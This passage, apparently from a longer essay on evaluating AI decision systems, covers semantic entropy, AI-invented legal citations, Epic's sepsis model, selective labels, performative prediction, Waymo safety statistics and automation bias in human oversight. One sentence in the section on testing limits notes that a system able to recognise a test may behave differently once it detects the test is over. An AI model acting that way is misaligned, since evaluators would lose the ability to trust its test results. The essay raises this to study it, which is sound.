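2. Group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Another language model can judge whether two answers imply each other.
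3. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of answers in group *i*, and calculate *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

*H* is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.33 if nine agree and one differs, and 2.30 if all ten differ. A clinic could choose a cutoff using past questions whose correct answers it knows, then send every question with a higher *H* to a doctor.

Grouping answers by meaning is the important step, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Without it, ten phrasings of one correct diagnosis would look like ten different answers.

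The method catches errors that vary from one attempt to the next, such as invented birthdays, but misses errors that the model repeats. In ten attempts to count the letter D, DeepSeek-V3 gave only two different answers, both wrong. *H* would be at most 0.69 for these answers, well below its value for ten different birthdays. If a false claim about a drug appears throughout the training text, a model may repeat it every time, and *H* will be zero. Training that makes answers more uniform could also lower *H* without making the answers more accurate.

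Semantic entropy can raise false alarms too. A model asked five times to name a drug for high blood pressure might name five different drugs, all good answers. Semantic entropy measures disagreement, so it suits questions with one right answer. It also multiplies the computation needed for each question by the number of attempts. It is a useful filter, but a low value doesn't give a doctor much reason to skip a check she would otherwise have made.

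### Invented cases in court

In June 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. They had used ChatGPT for legal research, and their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. When a model is asked for more text about a case it has invented, it continues from text that already includes that case, so its answer is not an independent check.

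Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in December 2025. By 10 October 2026 the database contained 2,184 cases, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Of these, 1,492 were from the United States, including 885 that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers.

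The total keeps growing, but new cases may be arriving more slowly. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Models may have improved, lawyers may have become more careful, or judges may have stopped writing about every false citation. The database can't settle the question because it counts only the errors that courts caught. As Vaquill points out, nobody knows how many filings prepared with AI went unchallenged, so the share of filings that contain an error can't be calculated from it.

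Penalties for citing invented cases vary widely. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a federal judge in Brooklyn found in October 2026 that a lawyer had broken the rules by citing an invented case but imposed no sanction, as Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) explains. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case where the defendant's lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After the court challenged him, he filed two more documents with false citations. In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a trial. In October, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 towards the other side's costs.

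False citations have also reached decisions about prosecution. A senior prosecutor in England relied on a nonexistent judgment when she decided in April 2026 to continue prosecuting a boy for something he allegedly did at age 11, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). The citation reportedly came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered the error after they received the written record in October. The High Court called the first prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory but held that the mistake did not change the outcome.

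### Where checking is cheap

The error in the boy's case lasted for more than five months, although anyone who looked up the citation could have found it in a few minutes. A legal citation names a court, a year and a number, which a lawyer can check in a database independent of the language model. In most lawsuits, the opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check, because a false citation damages the side that filed it. In this case, they couldn't check the citation until the prosecution disclosed its reasons.

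A model's poor sense of its own errors matters much less when people can check its output quickly. A lawyer may need hours to find a relevant case but only a minute to confirm that a suggested case is real. Even if a third of the suggestions were invented, the tool could save time for a lawyer who checked them all. This is an argument for letting language models propose things that people can verify quickly, even if the models are poorly calibrated.

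Even in law, quickly checking whether a case exists catches only some of the errors. *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (Legal Reader, 2026) reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors. In 53% of them, the case did not exist. Another 26% misdescribed a real case, and 20% attributed a false quotation to one. A lawyer can search a decision for a quotation, but has to read and understand the decision to know whether a filing describes it fairly. In February 2026, a US appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of misdescribed cases and false quotations (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026).

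People who use research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still need to read those documents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that such tools for lawyers still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those figures predate the newest models, so current tools may do better. But retrieval may also replace invented cases with real ones that don't support the point they're cited for, and these errors take longer to catch.

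Some medical claims are as easy to check as a citation. A pharmacist can compare a suggested dose with a standard reference, for example. Other claims, such as a model's estimate that a patient has a 15% chance of sepsis, can't be looked up. A doctor can judge that estimate only from the model's record over many similar patients.

The effort needed to check a model's answer can depend on what the answer is. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient's 300-page record mentions an allergy to penicillin. If the model answers "yes, on page 212", she can turn to that page. If it answers "no", she has to search the whole record to confirm it, which is the work she wanted to avoid. Before relying on a "no", a hospital would need to know how often the model misses an allergy in records that people have read in full.

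## Does accuracy in tests carry over to use?

A hospital that checks a model against several thousand past records learns how often the model was wrong about those patients, but it needs to know how often the model will be wrong about next year's. The two rates can differ because the new patients are unlike the old ones, the records leave out some outcomes, staff act on the predictions and change what happens, or the worst failures are too rare to have appeared in the test. Epic's sepsis alarm has had several of these problems.

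### The sepsis alarm at Michigan

Epic released the first version of its model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication, Epic had built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient visits to three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. As noted earlier, the model ranked patients correctly only 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had claimed. At the alert threshold tested, it missed two thirds of the septic patients, yet it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. In 1,000 such stays, it would raise alerts in 180, of which about 23 would involve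 sepsis, and it would miss another 47 with sepsis.

Epic disputed the study (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). One of the Michigan researchers said the two sides had defined sepsis differently, and he did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Epic's definition relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to matter to doctors or patients.

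The timing of the scores also affected the result. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection. Counting this as a successful prediction credits the model with the doctor's work. The Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

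Distribution shift probably explains some of the rest. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of the first version gave figures from 47% (worse than guessing) to 83%. Nobody has worked out how much of the gap came from different patients and how much from different ways of scoring the model.

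A hospital can sometimes predict, before it buys a model, how a different mix of patients will affect the model's accuracy. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that gives more weight to the test cases that resemble the new population. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. In a test group that is 80% young, its error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. A hospital whose patients are half young and half old should expect 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%. The calculation works only if the model is as accurate for the new hospital's older patients as it was for those in the test. If the new hospital's older patients are more often on chemotherapy, and nobody adjusted for that, the estimate will be wrong.

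### What Epic changed

In 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed several criticisms of the first and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same patients in four health systems. The table gives the range across the four systems, with each threshold set to catch 60% of septic patients.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
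|---|---|---|
| How often it ranks a septic patient above a non-septic one | 65% to 84% | 82% to 92% |
| Share of alerted patients who develop sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

This time, Epic's own figures for the new version, 83% to 86%, were close to those of outside evaluators. The improvement is good evidence that developers can correct faults once an independent test has exposed them. However, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

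The new figures also depend on counting an alert as correct if the patient becomes septic at any later time in the same stay, even days afterwards. Half of Michigan's patients had at least 93 scores, so a long stay gives a patient many chances to set off an alert. If an alert counts only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff must handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case they catch. Hospitals can block repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. A hospital that wants a nurse to act on each alert should therefore ask for accuracy per alert, because accuracy per stay will look much better.

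### Outcomes that nobody can see

A larger or more recent test set does not help if outcomes are missing for a particular kind of case. This is the selective labels problem that the bail study faced. Banks have it too, because they see defaults only among the applicants they approved.

The table describes 1,000 imaginary defendants whom a model rated before judges decided whom to release.

| Model's rating | Released | Released and committed a new crime | Detained | Detained but would have committed one |
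|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 540 | 54 (10%) | 60 | Unknown |
| High risk | 160 | 64 (40%) | 240 | Unknown |

The 40% reoffending rate covers only the high-risk defendants whom judges released. The rate for all 400 high-risk defendants could be as low as 16%, if none of the detained would have committed a crime, or as high as 76%, if all of them would have. Testing a million defendants instead of 1,000 would not narrow this range, because judges would still have detained the same share.

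The true rate among detained defendants depends on why judges detained them. If judges detained defendants who made threats in court, and the model had no record of the threats, the rate is probably above 40%. If they detained people who couldn't afford bail, it may be close to 40%.

The gap can also distort what a model learns in training. Suppose judges release 19-year-olds only when a parent comes to court and promises to supervise them, and the file doesn't mention the parent. The released 19-year-olds stay out of trouble, so the model learns that 19-year-olds are low risk, and its predictions are accurate when tested on other released defendants. A court that followed the model would start releasing 19-year-olds without supervision and only then discover the error.

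Researchers can work around selective labels in several ways, but each requires an assumption or a compromise. One method assumes that the file contains everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. Researchers can then use released defendants with similar files to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. The example of the missing parent shows how easily this assumption fails.

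The New York bail study instead used differences between judges. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 72 commit a new crime. The lenient judge releases 800, of whom 132 do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the extra 200 people account for the extra 60 offenders, a rate of 30%. This method estimates the crime rate among people whom only the strict judge would jail, but not among the 200 whom both would jail, who may well be the most dangerous.

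When neither method is safe, researchers can report a range. If the high-risk defendants who were detained are between half and twice as likely to reoffend as those released, then 20% to 80% of the 240 detained would have reoffended, and the rate for all 400 high-risk defendants is between 28% and 64%. A court might find that range too wide to act on, but reporting only the 40% rate among released defendants would hide the uncertainty about the detained ones.

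Another option is to predict an outcome that is recorded for everyone. In child welfare, for example, a county learns whether a child later had to leave home only if it investigated the first report, but it can see whether any family was reported again. Coston and colleagues point out that people report poor families and families of colour more often, whatever the true risk to the child, so predictions of new reports partly reflect these reporting patterns rather than risk. Lenders have a cleaner solution. They can approve a small random sample of the applicants they would normally refuse and see who repays. Releasing a random sample of defendants whom judges consider dangerous is much harder to defend.

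Selective labels can hide unfairness as well as error. Coston and colleagues report that in one study of consumer lending, differences in a model's performance between groups looked notably smaller among approved applicants than they were among all applicants.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A test on past records also assumes that the outcome will be the same whether or not anyone sees the prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory for cases where seeing the prediction changes the outcome.

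Let *θ* stand for a model's settings and *D(θ)* for the population of cases that results when an institution uses the model with those settings. Ordinary training treats the population as fixed and looks for the settings with the lowest average loss. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the population depend on the model. They call a model performatively stable if no other settings would have a lower average loss on the cases that result from its own use. If ℓ(*z*; *θ*) is the loss on case *z*, the stable settings *θ*_S satisfy

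*θ*_S = the *θ* that minimises E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*_S).

Suppose, for example, that a sepsis alarm displays a risk *θ*, and that staff treat infections earlier when *θ* is higher. In one group of patients, 30% would become septic without a warning, and the rate with the alarm is 0.30 − 0.5*θ*. A model that was perfectly calibrated on old records displays 30%. Staff treat infections earlier and only 15% become septic, so the model now seems to overstate the risk by a factor of two. Epic or the hospital retrains it on the new records, and it displays 15%. Staff then treat infections later, and the rate rises to 22.5%. After more rounds of retraining, the displayed risk settles at 20%, which matches the actual rate.

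Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges in this way if the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved and if the population does not react too strongly to changes in the model. In the sepsis example, with squared error as the loss, the rate has to change by less than one percentage point for every point the displayed risk changes. If staff reacted more strongly, each retraining could overshoot by more than the last.

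Fewer patients became septic with the inaccurate model (15%) than with the stable, accurate one (20%). A fall in accuracy after release can therefore mean that an alarm is working, so a hospital has to measure what happens to patients as well as the system's calibration in use.

Alerts can also inflate their own measured accuracy. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing from some other cause, the patient then meets the research definition of sepsis and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured for Epic's second version. They think the effect was limited because the recorded rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level, and because all four health systems had already been using alerts from the first version. But the rate could also have stayed steady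 if the alerts prevented some cases and caused a similar number of patients to be wrongly counted as septic.

A hospital can avoid the problem by running a new model silently and comparing its hidden scores with what happens to patients. Wong and colleagues could not do this for both versions at once because the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients. A hospital can also show alerts for a random half of patients and compare deaths in the two halves, which measures the benefit of the alerts directly.

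### What a clean test can prove

If a system makes no serious mistakes in a test, its failure rate could be zero, or low but not zero. A simple rule gives the highest plausible rate.

Let *p* be the chance of failure in each trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the limit at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

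Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean test would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

In Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals, physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals. If they find no dangerous decisions, the rate of such decisions could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. Finding one would raise that limit to about 1.9%, and finding two to about 2.5%. The real rate may be far lower, but 250 checks are too few to reliably distinguish a program that makes one dangerous decision in 100 from one that makes one in 10,000. To show that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, a state would need about 30,000 checks without a dangerous decision.

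The rule also assumes that the trials are representative of later use. Patients who volunteer for a new service in its first months may have simpler prescriptions than those who use it later. If so, the results of the 250 checks apply only to patients like the volunteers.

### Driverless cars

The rule's best-known application is to driverless cars, which can be judged against a clear standard, human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the American research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe. They put the 2013 death rate into the formula above and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that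 distance.

This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years of driving. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could show that driverless cars are safe by test driving them before selling them.

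In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Peter Bishop (2016), a safety engineer, replied that testers could count crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are much more common, and seat belts and airbags will still prevent many of them from being fatal. Bishop put the distance needed at about one million miles. In the same discussion, Thomas (2016) added that this would work only if the cars encountered the same conditions as human drivers, just as often.

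Ten years later, self-driving cars have covered enough miles to test Bishop's suggestion. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles in the five areas in Waymo's safety data. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its published rates and percentages imply roughly these numbers.

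| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

Waymo produced these figures itself, but researchers can check them against crash reports that the company must file with the federal regulator, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, also found that driverless cars crashed less often than people (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). Its researchers had to adjust the comparison because people don't report around half of their crashes, while companies have had to report even minor scrapes. The evidence that these cars do better on injuries than the average driver on these streets is now very strong.

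The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't show that the cars cause fewer deaths, because that distance is enough only if there are no fatal crashes. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, died after riding into the back of a Waymo car and being hit by another vehicle. The Waymo was apparently not at fault, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, but Kalra and Paddock's standard counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths.

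Thomas's condition matters here too. Waymo's comparison excludes motorways, and its five areas have little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars use only city roads that the company has mapped in advance. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones, so the results don't establish that a Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver. The data also combine several versions of the software. A safe record for last year's version is useful evidence about this year's, but an update could introduce a fault that earlier driving could not have revealed.

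The independence assumption can also fail. Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put out traffic lights across the city, and groups of Waymo cars stood motionless at junctions. A thousand cars with the same software may all fail together in a citywide power cut, so they provide one test of how the software handles it rather than a thousand independent ones.

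### When testing cannot be enough

Aviation rules call for some critical systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight, or about 114,000 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that software meets such a standard.

Their argument also covers what one may believe after a long run of success. Suppose that an engineer has no idea of the failure rate beforehand and treats every rate as equally likely. After *t* hours without failure, the chance that the system will run for another *s* hours without failure is

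*t* / (*t* + *s*).

A system that has worked perfectly for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of getting through the next 1,000, and the same is true of any two equal periods. To be 99% sure that a fleet will fly 10 million hours without a failure, the engineer would need 990 million hours of perfect tests. Someone who starts with good reasons for confidence needs fewer hours, but those reasons have to come from somewhere other than the tests.

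Engineers can examine every path through a short program, and they can test every combination of inputs if there are only a few thousand. Nobody can do this for a language model, or for a car's vision system, which may never receive exactly the same image twice.

Redundancy helps when failures are independent. If two systems each miss one dangerous prescription in 10,000, both should miss the same one only once in 100 million. But if the second system also misses a tenth of the prescriptions that the first one misses, both will miss about one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times as many. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Models trained on the same data may share even more mistakes.

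Mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including ones that no tester thought of. But it shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be wrong or incomplete. Engineers could prove that a small checking program never lets a dose above a fixed limit reach the pharmacy, but not that each patient should be taking the drug, because nobody can write down exactly when a patient should. Checking a complicated model's output with a simple, proven program limits the worst outcomes without requiring anyone to prove much about the model.

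Kalra and Paddock suggested adding simulators, scenario tests and pilot studies to road tests, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering website. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Simulations like this can cover rare events cheaply, but only the kinds that their designers know about.

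Gradual exposure, as in the staged trial described earlier, limits how many people an undetected fault can harm. An agency might let a system handle 1,000 cases, then 2,000, then 4,000, as long as nothing serious goes wrong. If the agency began with no knowledge of the system's reliability, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives each new stage about an even chance of revealing a failure when that stage is as large as the total so far. Failures should therefore appear while the system is still handling few cases.

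If a system can recognise a test, all inferences from its test results are weaker, because the system may behave differently when it detects that the test is over.

### Watching a system after release

Supporters of early release can reply that a regulator doesn't have to find every fault beforehand if it can find and fix them afterwards. Waymo, for example, can correct a fault in every car with one update, whereas retraining a population of drivers takes years. Waymo also cites a RAND study which found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

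Monitoring works best when failures are visible, each failure does limited harm, and one body collects reports from every site. Suppose a fault harms one patient in 10,000. A national service that treats 5,000 patients a day would see a case about every two days and could find the pattern within weeks. A hospital that treats 20 a day would wait 500 days on average for its first case, and its staff would probably think it was bad luck.

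Waymo's record with school buses shows that monitoring is useful but can be slow. US drivers must stop when a school bus turns on its red lights and extends its stop arms. After Waymo cars drove past stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin, the company recalled its software in December 2025. It said it had finished installing the correction on 17 November. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles (Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026)).

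In November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began examining whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents the agency knew about had happened after the date of the correction. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these failures would not appear in the crash figures above. In June, Waymo had also recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Regulators found these faults before they were known to have killed anyone, which supports the case for monitoring. But a correction is also a new version of the software, so it has to be tested too.

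Monitoring can miss the harm a model does when nobody checks the relevant outcomes or when those outcomes cannot be observed. Hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model for about three years before the Michigan study showed how many patients it missed, although every hospital had the records to check. Courts cannot learn which of the people they jailed would have obeyed the law if released, however long they monitor a bail model.

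Monitoring also comes too late if the first failure does more damage than people are willing to accept. A wrong prescription renewal may make one patient ill, and the program can then be corrected for the rest. But if a system controls a dam or a power grid, the first serious fault could kill thousands of people or black out a whole region. In such cases, the evidence has to come before release. If it can't, the remaining choices are to give the system less authority or not to use it.

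## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Institutions often have a person check each output before anyone acts on it, to catch faults that tests miss. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a practitioner authorised every renewal in the first phase of Utah's prescription trial. Human review makes decisions safer only if reviewers find the errors and leave the correct outputs alone.

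Suppose a program recommends renewing a drug for a man whose kidneys have begun to fail, which makes his usual dose dangerous. The physician who reviews the renewal must notice the problem, which requires looking at his latest kidney test, not just the recommendation. She must know better than the program what the result means for the dose. She also needs enough time to open the record and the authority to refuse the renewal. If each of these four conditions held independently in 80% of cases, she would stop only about 41% of the errors (0.8⁴).

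Often the hardest condition to meet is that reviewers know better than the system. An institution usually adopts a system because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to correct it. However, people can add something useful without being better than the system overall, as the radiologists in the X-ray study showed.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a human overseer would.

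The results are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was mainly in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), as most high-stakes decisions require. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, people with AI did better than the better of the two alone (+0.19). That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

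Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments that used the same design and equally accurate AI.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
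| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which is plausible, but they did not test this directly. If they're right, oversight works worst on tasks that AI does better than an institution's staff, which are the tasks where institutions most want to use it. But the results are averages, and a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still prevent the few most harmful mistakes.

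Most of those experiments predate current language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) provide an update on generative AI. They had AI agents find and read the studies, and checked samples of the agents' work themselves. Across 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review, they found that people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but fell further short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results address the second comparison, and errors by the agents could have affected both. Still, more capable AI does not seem to have solved the problem.

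### When the advice is wrong

Human review has to work as a safeguard when the AI's advice is bad, but average results combine those cases with ones where the advice is good. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

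| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is automation bias, which experience reduced but didn't eliminate. A real product would probably make mistakes less often than this imaginary one, so the figures don't measure how many errors radiologists miss in practice.

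Doctors who know about the problem are still vulnerable to it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

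Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. After statistical adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points. If the bad advice affected only the three cases that contained it, it lowered scores in those cases by about 28 points on average. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented a larger loss.

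The trial also had no group without AI, so it couldn't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that in a simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided. The review adds that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check.

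Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and deliberation. The two Wharton researchers predicted that people who consult AI while reasoning would do this, and ran three experiments with 1,372 participants. Participants took an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but simple arithmetic gives 5.

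A press report, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, notes that the experiments also examined time pressure and incentives, both of which affect reviewers at work. The puzzles are a useful test because anyone willing to think for a minute can check the answer. If people still accept a wrong answer, the cause is more likely to be a lack of effort than of expertise. A doctor who could lose her licence has more reason to make that effort than a volunteer solving puzzles.

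Evidence from practice is mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted a quarter of these readings, and 10% of the cases led to needless treatment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics where a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not tell which doctors had received the chatbot's reports from the notes they wrote, so they found no sign of copying. This may be because the doctors still examined and questioned each patient themselves.

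### Loss of skill

A reviewer's ability may also decline once an AI system does most of the task. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, some before the centres introduced it and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

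If the patients were similar, these doctors were missing about a fifth of the cases they would once have found. The researchers told The Hospitalist, a medical news site, that all of the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. But the study used existing records and did not assign procedures at random, so the patients or the doctors' workload might have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

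AI may have a different effect on people who are still learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study covered only six doctors, too few to outweigh the Polish result or to confirm that AI training helps.

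Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades. They teach pilots how each automated mode can fail and encourage them to fly by hand now and then, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. A hospital could likewise schedule some colonoscopies without AI, which would keep its doctors in practice and show whether their detection rate was falling. Those patients, however, would go without whatever benefit the AI provides.

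### Oversight as a reason to approve bad systems

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that a person must have discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, though none defines it precisely.

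Green argues that people can't reliably provide the protection these policies assume. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. US judges, by contrast, often overrule a risk tool's advice to release a defendant, and some treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. But staff who used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool overrode many of its errors. Judges' overrides are also hard to evaluate because of the selective labels problem, which is that we can only observe whether defendants reoffend or miss court if they are released.

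His second argument is that people accept tools they would otherwise reject when they are promised oversight. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and if it can, it raises all the concerns about error and bias that discretion was supposed to settle. Similarly, Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as a mere "second opinion" when people objected.

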